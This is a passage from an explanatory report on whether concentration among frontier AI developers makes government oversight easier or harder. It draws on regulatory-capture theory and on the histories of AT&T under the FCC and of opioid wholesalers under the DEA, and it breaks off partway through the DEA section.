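# Does market concentration make oversight of frontier AI safety easier or harder?

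## Who builds frontier AI, and the two arguments about concentration

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. At the end of 2026, these are chiefly Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. They write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments worry that these abilities could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and that developers may lose control of their systems. Several governments now test the models, and some have begun to write rules for the companies that make them.

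A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and no more than five are in the front rank. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of an industry's output, revenue or capacity. People disagree about how it affects those who oversee AI safety. One argument is that a handful of firms is easier to watch, and easier to bring to an agreement, than a large number would be. The opposing argument is that a handful of very rich firms, each knowing far more about its products than any official does, will end up shaping the rules meant to bind them.

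### Why so few firms

To train a frontier model, a company runs huge numbers of specialized chips for months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it performs well. The company has to pay for this before the model has any customers. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain that because training is expensive and answering one more query costs very little, a developer's average cost keeps falling as it gains users. One model can also do many jobs, so it is cheaper for one company to cover law, coding and customer service than for three companies to train a model each.

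The extreme case is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. This means C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a quantity Q. In a hypothetical example, training a model costs $1 billion and serving the whole market costs another $1 billion. One firm would spend $2 billion, while two firms that each trained a model and split the market would spend $3 billion between them.

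The inputs are scarce too. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of later work by the same two economists for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), lists chips, data and skilled researchers as the bottlenecks. It estimates that computing power in frontier models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year over fifteen years. *AI monopolies*, a digest of the same research in the journal Economic Policy, cites an estimate of $650 million for training Google's Gemini, with costs at the frontier doubling every six months. At that pace, a training run would cost sixteen times as much after two years. The digest also reports that 79 percent of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawler, which hurts a latecomer more than a company that gathered its text early or owns a large platform.

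Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, accept part of this picture in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They agree that only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI work at the leading edge, but argue that following is much cheaper than leading. Capability rises with computing power along a power law, so each further step costs a multiple of the last, while better algorithms keep lowering the cost of matching any level that somebody has already reached. They add that developers now improve models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems in purpose-built environments and learns from its successes, so a large user base no longer gives a developer a decisive data advantage.

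The record up to late 2024 fits them fairly well. By October of that year, according to the INET summary, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 19 months earlier. Few firms are at the frontier, but many are only a year or two behind it.

### The market in 2026

Cotra (2026) estimates in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another in capability in June 2026. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, are less capable than these companies' models. On September 1, closed models held the top four places on a widely used benchmark index and open-weight models held the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

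Money is spread much more unevenly than capability. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) puts US companies' spending on data centers at three-quarters of a trillion dollars in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annual run rate (recent sales scaled up to a year) above $65 billion in August and described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out, yet Z.ai took in only $105 million in 2025. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and if it doubles again, Anthropic's run rate will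 still be about 300 times as large.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months between open and closed models since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models of all kinds have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that an American model was at the frontier throughout.

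Government testers rate Chinese models lower. In April, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest American models at cyberattack tasks. Because the tests and the models differ, the difference between the three-month and eight-month estimates doesn't mean much. For an overseer worried about hacking, the joint British and American result is probably more useful than a general index. All of these comparisons cover only released models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case the true lead is longer and outsiders can't measure it.

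These lags limit what concentration can do for safety. While only three or four companies have a dangerous capability, an overseer has to watch only those companies. Some months later an open-weight model has it too, and the overseer then has to watch everyone who has downloaded the model. Having few firms at the frontier therefore gives overseers more time, and the best current estimates of how much range from three to eight months.

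Concentration differs in other layers of the industry. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Nvidia long had a near-monopoly in training chips, which Google now challenges with its own chips. Three providers hold 66 to 70 percent of the market for cloud computing (rented data-center capacity), but this is a rough figure from *Economic Power Lock-in*, a secondary compilation. OpenAI had about 60 percent of the consumer chatbot market in January, according to Frazier (2026) in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*.

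The layers also overlap. Google makes models and chips and rents out computing power, Microsoft has a deep partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon has ties to Anthropic. So there is no single answer to how concentrated AI is, and a government that finds the model market too scattered to police may find the chip market easier. Belfield proposes using the chip market for this, by letting companies amass advanced chips only if they submit to oversight.

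### Four tasks and the case for few firms

Oversight is the work of seeing what firms do, setting rules for them, getting them to act together and enforcing the rules. These are different jobs:

1. Seeing means finding out what a firm is building and how it behaves, through reports, inspections or pre-deployment testing (evaluation of a model by a government or independent body before its public release).
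2. Setting rules means deciding what firms must and must not do, and writing it down in a form that fits the technology.
3. Getting joint action means bringing rivals to do something together that none would do alone, such as holding back a risky release.
4. Enforcing means making a rule stick against a firm that breaks it.

An industry's structure can help with one of these and hurt another. For example, a telephone monopoly may be easy to monitor but impossible to punish. The histories that follow, from telephones to medicines to banking, are therefore each assessed on all four.

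The argument for having few firms is that overseeing them takes fewer examiners. If a government needs 20 examiners to follow one frontier developer properly, it needs 120 for six developers and 1,200 for 60. Governments would struggle to find 1,200, because people who understand how to train a frontier model can earn far more by training one.

This calculation slightly overstates the advantage of concentration because it holds the work per firm fixed, and a firm ten times larger may well take more than 20 people to follow. But some of the work is done only once per firm, such as gaining secure access, learning how the engineers organize their experiments, and finding out who actually makes decisions. Belfield adds that a frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs vast, visible and expensive infrastructure. Only a few companies can manage one, once or twice a year each, so international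 governance can focus on five to ten firms. Rules can be narrow for the same reason, applying only above a threshold of computing power and exempting the rest of the industry. Belfield acknowledges that all this depends on scale remaining the main way to increase capability. If distributed training or much better algorithms let small groups reach the frontier, the approach loses most of its appeal.

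Having few firms should help most with joint action. Six firms form 15 pairs that have to trust each other, while 60 firms form 1,770. Firms in a small group also have more reason to be careful. If an accident cost the whole industry $12 billion in lost business, the careless firm would bear $4 billion of the loss in a market of three equal firms, but only $200 million in a market of 60, with its rivals bearing the rest. Vipra and Korinek argue in general terms that competition may push AI developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, and that concentration may let them take fuller account of the risks they create.

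### The case against

The other side worries about regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Most of the theory comes from two works by American economists.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest do not automatically act on it. If a benefit reaches every member of a group, including those who did nothing to get it, each member does best by letting the others provide it. In a larger group, each member's share is smaller and it is more likely that nobody acts. In a small group, though, one member may gain enough to make it worth providing the benefit alone. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

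Suppose a rule would cost an industry $6 billion, and a $50 million campaign would stop it. With three equal firms, each stands to lose $2 billion, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign, even if it had only slightly better than one chance in 40 of working. With 600 equal firms, each stands to lose $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. At least six would have to split the cost before any of them came out ahead, and each would rather let others pay. A firm that funds the campaign alone breaks even in an industry of 120 firms if the campaign is certain to succeed, or 12 firms if it has one chance in ten. Belfield's count of five to ten frontier developers is below both numbers.

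The public is the largest group. If the same rule were worth $10 billion to a country of 330 million people, each person would gain about $30, which is too little to make many of them read the draft. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) draws on Olson to argue that the diffuse interests of voters rarely match the narrow interests of a regulated industry.

Olson explains why industries are good at resisting rules. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) goes further and argues that industries often want them. A state can subsidize a firm, fix prices in its favor or, most usefully, keep competitors out, and politicians need the votes and money that an organized industry can deliver in return. Stigler concluded, in the passage that Dickinson quotes, that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The same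 could happen in AI. A safety test that costs $10 million adds 1 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar model and doubles the cost of a $10 million one. A large developer might favor such a test out of real concern and still benefit from its effect on smaller rivals. Thresholds like those Belfield describes are one way to avoid that effect.

Neither calculation settles how actual industries behave, because real firms are unequal and face opponents with money of their own. Large groups do organize, as Olson knew, usually because a trade association offers members something they can't get elsewhere. And small groups can split. In a 2026 New York congressional primary, political committees linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of the argument over AI safety. Economists have used data to test whether concentrated industries spend more on politics.

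Olson's reasoning also supports the case for few firms. Small groups are better at providing shared benefits of every kind, including a pact to be careful as well as a lobbying victory. But one firm out of three can pay for a lobbying campaign alone, while a pact to slow down needs all three, costs each of them revenue, gives each a reason to cheat and may breach competition law. In theory, concentration should therefore help lobbying more than it helps restraint.

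### Three ways to capture an overseer

Lobbying money is the most familiar route to regulatory capture, along with campaign donations and the prospect of a well-paid industry job after government service. It also leaves the best records, since many countries require firms to disclose what they spend.

Capture by expertise can happen without money changing hands. Every overseer faces information asymmetry, the gap between what a firm knows about its own products and what its overseer can find out. An agency that can't test a product itself has to ask the manufacturer, and the answer comes with the manufacturer's framing of the problem. Dickinson cites work by another legal scholar which finds that agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies fully, so they turn to the regulated industry for guidance. Concentration makes this worse because if only three companies know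 how to build something, an agency can learn about it only from those three, and none of them is neutral.

Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook. They meet the same executives every month, studied at the same universities and perhaps worked at the same firms before moving into government through the "revolving door". They come to believe sincerely that what is good for the firms is sensible policy. This kind of capture is the hardest to detect, because an official may also agree with a company simply because the company is right. Different kinds of capture also need different remedies. Spending limits do nothing about officials' reliance on firms for expertise, and a well-funded government laboratory does little about a shared outlook if it hires all its staff from the three firms it tests.

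### Who argues what about AI

Vipra and Korinek expect concentration to help developers take account of safety risks but also to contribute to regulatory capture. Their strongest warning, in the *Economic Policy* digest, is that AI monopolies could grow powerful enough to steer regulation and deregulation to their own benefit. They propose keeping the market open to challengers and regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities. The second proposal itself risks capture, since a utility regulator is just the sort of body Stigler thought industries acquire.

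Schneier and Sanders, writing in July 2026, are much less divided. They call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society. In their view, Anthropic and OpenAI, despite their quarrels over safety rules, both profit from the idea that their products are so powerful that controlling them is the most important problem in the world. They want state regulation, taxes on AI computation, and AI models under public control. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, makes a similar argument from the perspective of competition. He argues that the American giants would love to stop competing with each other and be protected from China, and that talk of danger may help them get both. Even if this claim about their motives is correct, the dangers could still be real.

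People who distrust incumbents recommend different policies. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape any AI-specific law and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave the field to the general law of fraud, negligence and contract. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the institute's Adam Thierer, who observes that AI incumbents often write regulation. Frazier wants more competitors, with public data and public computing power to help them start, but warns that when regulators occasionally tried to open up Western Union's telegraph market, some of their interventions entrenched the company further. Frazier also concedes the other side's main point, that having many labs at the frontier may make loss of control or the theft of model weights more likely, but argues that stagnation and capture under concentration are certain,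 while those harms are only possible. "Certain" is too strong, because an industry with three leaders a few months apart does not look stagnant. Goldstein and Salib recommend nearly the opposite policy. They argue that the market is already competitive enough, that some market power rewards innovation, and that antimonopoly regulators should do nothing for now.

Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a lab which controls access to the frontier starts to see itself as the frontier's governor. This differs from capture theory, in which firms influence the regulator, because the lab makes the decision itself without being asked to.

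### One merged project

If few firms are easier to oversee than many, a single project should be easier still, and some people have proposed one. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured sites. It would begin with a pilot, grow as results came in, absorb the remaining projects and eventually make agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that costs will soon put frontier training out of reach of all but the richest companies and states anyway. The realistic alternatives would then be a giant company or a single nation's program, and Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than either. Belfield expects building such institutions to take years or decades.

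Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August, that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should take them over, run their research like the national laboratories and treat their computing operations like a public utility. This doesn't quite reverse their column of a month earlier on the evils of concentrated power, because their objection is to private control. They expect Congress to supervise public labs more strictly than venture capitalists supervise private ones, and they expect the public labs to drop the race to ever larger training runs.

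A merged project would make monitoring and joint action nearly trivial, since there would be one site to inspect and no rival to agree with. Setting and enforcing rules would be harder, because the government would be writing rules for itself and punishing itself for breaking them. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligent AI arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. The figures are largely the writer's gut estimates, so the reasoning behind them is more useful. Routes through a company's leader total only about 8 percent, chiefly because the company's home government would notice it growing too strong and could step in. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes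 is a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. A national project would put those two on the same side from the start. Belfield's version includes allies, which is a partial safeguard because several governments would have to go along, though their ability to refuse would depend on who held the chips.

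## The Bell System and its regulators, 1913 to 1984

American telephone service was highly concentrated for most of the twentieth century. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled the local companies that served most of the country's telephones, the long-distance lines that joined them, the manufacturer Western Electric and a research laboratory, Bell Labs, which together were known as the Bell System. From 1934 a single agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), regulated the system's interstate business. If having fewer firms makes oversight easier, the FCC should have found its work fairly easy, because it had one dominant firm to watch.

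AT&T first accepted limits in 1913, under threat of an antitrust case. In a settlement called the Kingsbury Commitment, it gave up its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union and agreed to let independent telephone companies that didn't compete with it use its long-distance network. Congress loosened these terms with the Willis Graham Act of 1921, which let AT&T buy competing telephone companies under a federal commission's supervision, because Congress saw nothing to gain from local competition. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president from 1907 to 1919, had wanted a single national system that would operate as a public utility, and the result was close to that. Reason's *Playing Monopoly…For Real*, an attack on the company in a libertarian magazine, goes further, claiming that AT&T worked for state and federal regulation to protect its monopoly, much as Stigler's theory of capture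 would predict.

The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC to make fast, efficient telephone service available to everyone at reasonable charges. The commission's powers were strong on paper. Carriers had to file their prices and conditions with it, keep their accounts as it prescribed, and get its approval before building new interstate lines.

### The Defense Department's letters

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolizing telephone equipment and asked a court to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company. The department settled seven years later for much less. Harold Greene, the federal judge who approved the company's breakup, traced the events between the suit and the settlement in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1982), relying on a 1959 House investigation.

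In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Labs asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the case suspended. Lovett wrote to the Attorney General the next month, although nobody in the Defense Department had independently checked whether a trial would interfere with war work. The Attorney General refused. AT&T tried again with the Eisenhower administration, and in the summer of 1953 the Defense Department asked the company for a memorandum on why the department should want the case to end. AT&T drafted one that read as though the department had written it. A week later the new defense secretary, Charles Wilson, signed a nearly identical letter to the Attorney General, warning that separating Western Electric would break up an organization on which critical defense projects depended.

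Attorney General Herbert Brownell probably needed little persuading. According to a memorandum by AT&T's general counsel, Brownell said at a judicial conference in June that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case." The Justice Department also asked the FCC whether the separation was essential. AT&T contacted each commissioner individually, and the FCC answered that it was not.

The consent decree of January 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to limit its business to regulated communications and license its patents to anyone who paid a reasonable royalty. A judge in New Jersey approved the decree at a hearing whose transcript is six pages long.

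AT&T did not need a captured FCC to get this result, because the Defense Department, its customer, would speak for it. Wilson's argument resembles "too big to fail", except that he was worried about losing a supplier rather than about a collapse. The argument may have been fair, since Western Electric and Bell Labs did important defense work. But the department was in no position to judge, because it had left the analysis to AT&T, the defendant. It also learned little from the House investigation. When AT&T asked for the papers that the department had given the investigators, it received them the next day.

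### Attaching other people's equipment

For decades, AT&T barred customers from attaching any device it had not supplied to its telephones or lines. The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to make calls more private. The FCC sided with AT&T, but in November 1956 a federal appeals court set aside the commission's order, holding that customers had the right to use their telephones in any reasonable way that benefited them and did not harm the public.

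The FCC changed its mind in 1968, when it ruled against AT&T in the Carterfone case. A maker of mobile radio equipment had challenged AT&T's ban on outside attachments. After the ruling, AT&T allowed rivals' equipment onto the network only through a protective device that it supplied itself. It argued that badly made equipment could harm the network in four ways, including voltages that might injure people and stray signals that might disrupt the switching.

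This safety argument had some merit, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences agreed that such a device was necessary. But the evidence at the later antitrust trial, as Greene summarized it, reflected poorly on AT&T. The company had required the device for rivals' products while connecting identical products of its own without one. Deliveries were slow, and the device was more elaborate and expensive than it needed to be. It also could not prevent all four harms. The FCC eventually replaced it with certification, which let any equipment that met published technical standards plug straight in. The network kept working, and AT&T could not prove at trial that the change had done any damage.

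The FCC deserves part of the blame. Certification had been an option since 1968, but the commission did not ask for technical comments on its proposed standards until 1975. During those seven years, AT&T was both the largest seller of telephones and the only party able to say which telephones were safe. Information asymmetry was at its worst here, and the FCC got around it only by adopting a written standard and using tests, instead of AT&T's opinion, to decide whether rivals' equipment met it.

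### Why the FCC could not establish AT&T's costs

The FCC's main job was to keep prices reasonable, and it used rate-of-return regulation to do this. Under this system, a company may collect revenue of R = E + r × B, where E is its yearly expenses, B is the depreciated value of its plant (the rate base) and r is the percentage return that the regulator allows. Any increase in E or B raises the permitted revenue, so the company has little reason to economize and some reason to overbuild. The regulator therefore has to examine E, B and r.

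The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Legislative and Regulatory Actions Needed to Deal With a Changing Domestic Telecommunications Industry* (1981) that the FCC had concentrated on AT&T's rate of return and paid little attention to its expenses and rate base. In 1980 AT&T's interstate expenses, including taxes, were about $13.7 billion, and its interstate rate base, the plant on which it earned the return, was about $29.2 billion. At the basic rate of 9.5 percent then in force, the return came to $2.8 billion, or a sixth of the total of expenses and return. The commission largely took the company's word for its expenses and rate base.

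The FCC held no formal investigation of AT&T's charges until 1965, relying instead on "continuing surveillance", which meant informal negotiation. Its one comprehensive attempt to examine AT&T's expenses and plant began in January 1971 and lasted six years. About 50 FCC staff and part-time consultants worked on it, AT&T supplied more than a million pages of documents, and the FCC alone spent about $4 million. Even so, the staff did not attempt a complete audit and mostly accepted AT&T's figures for what its plant had cost.

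The results were poor. The commission's staff found that AT&T had built far more long-distance capacity than it was using and proposed to remove $305.7 million from the rate base. AT&T did not dispute the idle capacity, which it attributed to growth forecasts that had proved too high. The commission refused to make the cut because it had approved new lines itself and so shared the blame. At the 8.5 percent return it allowed, the decision cost customers around $26 million a year. The commission also concluded that AT&T had not shown its maintenance spending to be reasonable. Maintenance was the largest category of operating expense, about $1.3 billion in 1972, but the commission allowed the whole sum because its staff had not shown it to be unreasonable. The administrative law judge who heard the case thought that probably nobody on the staff had the mix of engineering, accounting and management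 knowledge needed to understand the subject.

The FCC resolved to do better, but by 1980 its cost-analysis branch had no chief, one or two people were working on the subject, and nobody had followed up on maintenance. AT&T's 1978 earnings had apparently exceeded the permitted maximum by $99 million, and in August 1981 the FCC had still not decided what to do about it.

Some of this was due to lack of money. For fiscal 1981 the commission budgeted about $14 million and 322 positions to regulate every interstate telephone carrier, when the Bell System alone employed over a million people, or roughly 3,100 for each position. The size of the job depended much more on the size of the company than on the number of firms. The FCC's legal powers were also limited. Its power to approve construction covered "lines", which it generally read to exclude switching equipment, so by one official's estimate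 that power reached only 3 to 5 percent of the rate base. When AT&T did apply to build something, it had usually made the decision several years before.

Even with a bigger staff, the FCC would have faced a harder problem, which was how to divide the cost of equipment that several services shared. The same cables and buildings carried local calls, long-distance calls and private lines for businesses. Once AT&T faced competitors in some of these services but not others, the FCC needed to know the cost of each one separately. Otherwise AT&T could overcharge households and use the money to undercut its competitors. But there is no single correct way to divide a shared cost. Suppose a cable costs $100, and home callers account for 80 percent of the minutes on it but only half of the traffic in the busiest hour, which determines how big the cable has to be. Their share is $80 if the cost is divided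 by minutes and $50 if it is divided by busiest-hour traffic. The FCC spent 20 years on this question. GAO found that the FCC's first method was flawed, that its replacement was a stopgap, and that the accounting system any method depended on had not been revised.

Nobody knew whether local or long-distance service was subsidizing the other. AT&T always maintained that long-distance revenue held down the price of local service, but government witnesses at the antitrust trial testified that local customers were subsidizing long distance. Judge Harold Greene, who presided over the trial, noted that the dispute was still unresolved when the parties settled.

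### The Bell bill

By the mid-1970s AT&T had competitors in two markets. After Carterfone, about 400 firms were selling equipment to attach to telephone lines, and a series of FCC decisions beginning in 1969 had let companies such as MCI sell private long-distance lines to businesses. Reason reported that MCI spent $25 million on legal fees over six years before it could begin service, and that another entrant, Datran, filed for bankruptcy after fighting AT&T in court. Although the newcomers had less than 5 percent of these markets, AT&T asked Congress to stop them.

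The Consumer Communications Reform Act of 1976, known as the Bell bill, declared that duplicate telephone facilities were against the public interest. The FCC would have had to refuse a license to any specialized carrier whose service was "like or similar" to one that a telephone company already offered, and AT&T could have bought the carriers that went out of business as a result. The states would have taken over regulation of attached equipment, so a small manufacturer would have faced 50 regulators instead of one. AT&T argued that rivals would take the profitable business customers and leave households to pay for the rest of the network, and it warned of increases of 60 to 75 percent in home telephone rates.

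Senator Vance Hartke, an Indiana Democrat, introduced the Senate bill, and its backers included both the very conservative Jesse Helms and the very liberal George McGovern, according to Reason's *Washington Watch*. It had 16 sponsors in the Senate and 175 in the House, two-fifths of the House's members. The independent telephone companies also supported it, and the campaign reached small-town papers. In June 1976, The News-Journal (1976) of Raeford, North Carolina, carried an appeal for the bill that accused the FCC of taking powers Congress had never given it.

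*Consumer Communications Reform* (Williams 1977), a bulletin for the conservative Heritage Foundation, puts AT&T's spending on the campaign at more than $2.5 million in 1976 and another $342,000 in the first three months of 1977. Five of AT&T's rivals ran a joint committee against the bill on $270,000 a year. Representative Teno Roncalio and two senators, all from Wyoming, reintroduced the bill in January 1977, but neither chamber had scheduled hearings when the bulletin was written, and the House subcommittee reportedly gave it a low priority. Congress never passed it.

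No single reason for this is on record, but several are fairly clear. Hartke had left the Senate. The House subcommittee's chairman, Lionel Van Deerlin, led a broader rewrite of the 1934 act instead. The FCC had concluded that AT&T's claims of harm from competition had no basis, which removed much of the case for urgency. The opposition also had money. The specialized carriers and equipment makers had tiny telephone revenues, but they included or belonged to companies such as IBM, RCA, ITT and Southern Pacific. Olson's theory predicts that a dominant firm will beat a scattered public, but AT&T faced other large firms, each of which stood to lose enough to make a fight worthwhile. If AT&T had asked for the same law in 1960, before the FCC let rivals in, few companies would have had a reason to oppose it.

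### What the court could do

The Justice Department had sued again in November 1974, this time for the breakup of AT&T. Disputes over jurisdiction and appeals stopped the exchange of documents for more than 30 months. The trial began in January 1981, and the government called close to 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250. On January 8, 1982, with the trial almost over, the two sides settled. AT&T would keep long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs but give up its 22 local operating companies, which became seven regional companies at the start of 1984.

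AT&T and the Justice Department also tried to avoid a full review of the deal by filing it in New Jersey as a change to the 1956 decree. Greene insisted on a full review. Congress had passed the Tunney Act in 1974 to make judges examine antitrust settlements in public, and legislators had cited the 1956 decree as one of the settlements that showed the need for the law. Greene called the parties' reasoning "disingenuous", received more than 600 comments, and approved the new decree in August 1982 after requiring changes.

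In deciding whether a breakup was necessary, Greene had to consider the alternative, a detailed order telling AT&T how to behave, in light of the FCC's record. Two former chiefs of the bureau that regulated AT&T, Walter Hinchman and Bernard Strassburg, testified that the commission "is not and never has been capable of effective enforcement" against the company. They blamed its structure, its budget, and the difficulty of getting information from AT&T. Greene saw no prospect of improvement. AT&T had a history of switching to a new tactic whenever a regulator or court blocked the old one. A court that tried to keep up would need so many staff that it would amount to another FCC.

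While AT&T owned the local telephone companies, it could gain by giving MCI, a long-distance competitor, a bad connection or by charging local customers for the cost of long-distance service. Regulators could catch this only by understanding AT&T's engineering and its books. A breakup was a way to avoid needing that information, because a local company with no long-distance business had no reason to hinder MCI or shift long-distance costs onto local customers. This could work even if the FCC never worked out how to divide costs between the two services.

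The court also had better evidence than the regulator did. It could compel documents and testimony, and it could hear from AT&T's competitors, who knew from experience how long a connection took to arrive and what it cost. Their own lawsuits had already produced documents that the government sought for its case. Competition also improved the FCC, which had for decades put very little effort into overseeing a near-monopoly. Its telephone bureau's Washington staff grew from 131 in 1970 to 244 in 1977, and rivals' complaints gave it something specific to investigate.

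The breakup had causes besides the court and AT&T's rivals. New technology, especially microwave transmission, had made long-distance networks much cheaper to build, and MCI could not have existed without it. The FCC had also let competitors in, though hesitantly. AT&T might have fought for years longer if the settlement had not released it from the 1956 ban on entering other businesses, including computing. Even so, the remedy came 33 years after the Justice Department first asked for one, and a delay that long would make a remedy of little use against a technology that changes as fast as AI does.

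### What the monopoly did well

Thousands of customers and shareholders were happy with the Bell System. Williams noted that 31 percent of American households had a telephone in 1934 and 95 percent had one by 1977. By then the price of a daytime coast-to-coast call had fallen from $9.00 to $1.30 a minute. A single company could set one technical standard for the whole network, so that any telephone could reach any other, and could average its prices so that remote places paid no more than busy ones. It was also clear to everybody who was responsible when something went wrong.

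It is hard to say how much of this depended on monopoly. Americans also became much richer over those 43 years, and electronics became much cheaper. Bell served 82 percent of telephones, but 1,618 independent companies served the other 18 percent across about half the country's land area, so they provided a good deal of rural service. The certification of telephones showed that compatibility doesn't require common ownership. The argument for one responsible party is stronger. Greene accepted part of it, along with AT&T's claim that Bell Labs did better research because it was tied to a manufacturer and a working network. The settlement left Bell Labs with both, and it required the separated local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

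A failure six years after the breakup shows both the weakness and the strength of having one big network. On January 15, 1990, AT&T's long-distance service broke down for about nine hours, and roughly half of the calls on it failed. AT&T had recently installed the same new software in all 114 of its main long-distance switches. When a switch in New York reset itself after a minor fault, it signaled to its neighbors that it was working again. A programming error made some of those switches reset too. They then sent the same signals, and the failure spread across the country. The uniformity that made the network efficient had also put the same flaw in every switch. By then, callers who knew a competitor's dialing code could use its network instead, because the 1982 decree gave AT&T's rivals equal access to local lines.

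After more large failures in 1991, the FCC required telephone companies to notify it of major outages and then to report on the causes. It later set the threshold at failures that could affect 30,000 customers for at least 30 minutes. The commission had failed for decades to find out what a long-distance call cost, but it could now get a prompt account of each serious breakdown from the few companies that carried nearly all the traffic. Outages are hard to conceal because customers notice them and reporters ask about them, and the number of lines affected does not depend on how an accountant allocates the cost of a cable. Concentration made the reporting requirement easy to impose, but the FCC could rely on the reports because outsiders could check them.

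Frontier AI developers will have both kinds of secret. If a model breaks into another organization's computers, the victim may find out, so a duty to report such incidents has some chance of working like the outage rule. How thoroughly a company tested a model before release, and how many of its researchers really work on safety, are more like AT&T's maintenance costs, because only the company has the records and it decides what to count.

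## Three opioid wholesalers and the Drug Enforcement Administration

The FCC spent decades failing to find out what AT&T's services cost. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices both the legal trade in addictive medicines and the illegal drug trade, had much better information, because manufacturers and wholesalers had to report every shipment of opioid painkillers they sold. Wholesalers still sent millions of pills to tiny towns for years. More than 351,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2018. That total includes many deaths from heroin and illegally made fentanyl, as well as from prescription pills.

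### How concentrated the trade was

A drug wholesaler buys medicines from manufacturers and delivers them to pharmacies, hospitals and clinics. *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a report by the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, states that three companies, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, had about 85 percent of the national trade. Around 900 firms were registered with the DEA to distribute controlled substances. The three companies had combined revenue of more than $480 billion in 2017.

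Smaller rivals continued to leave the market. AmerisourceBergen bought H.D. Smith, a regional wholesaler with about $4 billion in drug revenue, in January 2018. Later that year Miami-Luken, an Ohio wholesaler with revenue of $165 million, closed and blamed a DEA case and a string of lawsuits. Enforcement can concentrate an industry, because a large company can pay to settle a case that would put a small one out of business.

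The 85 percent figure covers all medicines, but the opioid trade was less concentrated. After DEA's sales records for 2006 to 2012 became public, AmerisourceBergen argued in *Understanding the ARCOS Data* (2019) that the big three had shipped only 44 percent of the opioids. Its own share was 11.7 percent, compared with 31.6 percent of all prescription drugs. The company had an interest in making this point, but other counts agree. CNN (2019) reported that McKesson shipped 14.1 billion pills, the pharmacy chain Walgreens 12.6 billion and Cardinal 10.7 billion. A Washington Post analysis, reprinted in the Sun Journal, found that six companies shipped 75 percent of the pills: the three wholesalers, Walgreens, CVS and Walmart. DEA therefore had to watch six companies, still very few, to cover most of the opioid trade.

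### What DEA could see

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires everyone who makes, ships, prescribes or dispenses a controlled drug to register with the government. This is meant to prevent diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal hands. Wholesalers had two duties that should have helped the DEA spot diversion.

The wholesalers had to report their transactions at least once a quarter to a database called ARCOS, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System. ARCOS receives about 90 million transactions a year and tracks the most tightly controlled drugs from the factory to the pharmacy. It doesn't record which doctor wrote a prescription or which patient filled it.

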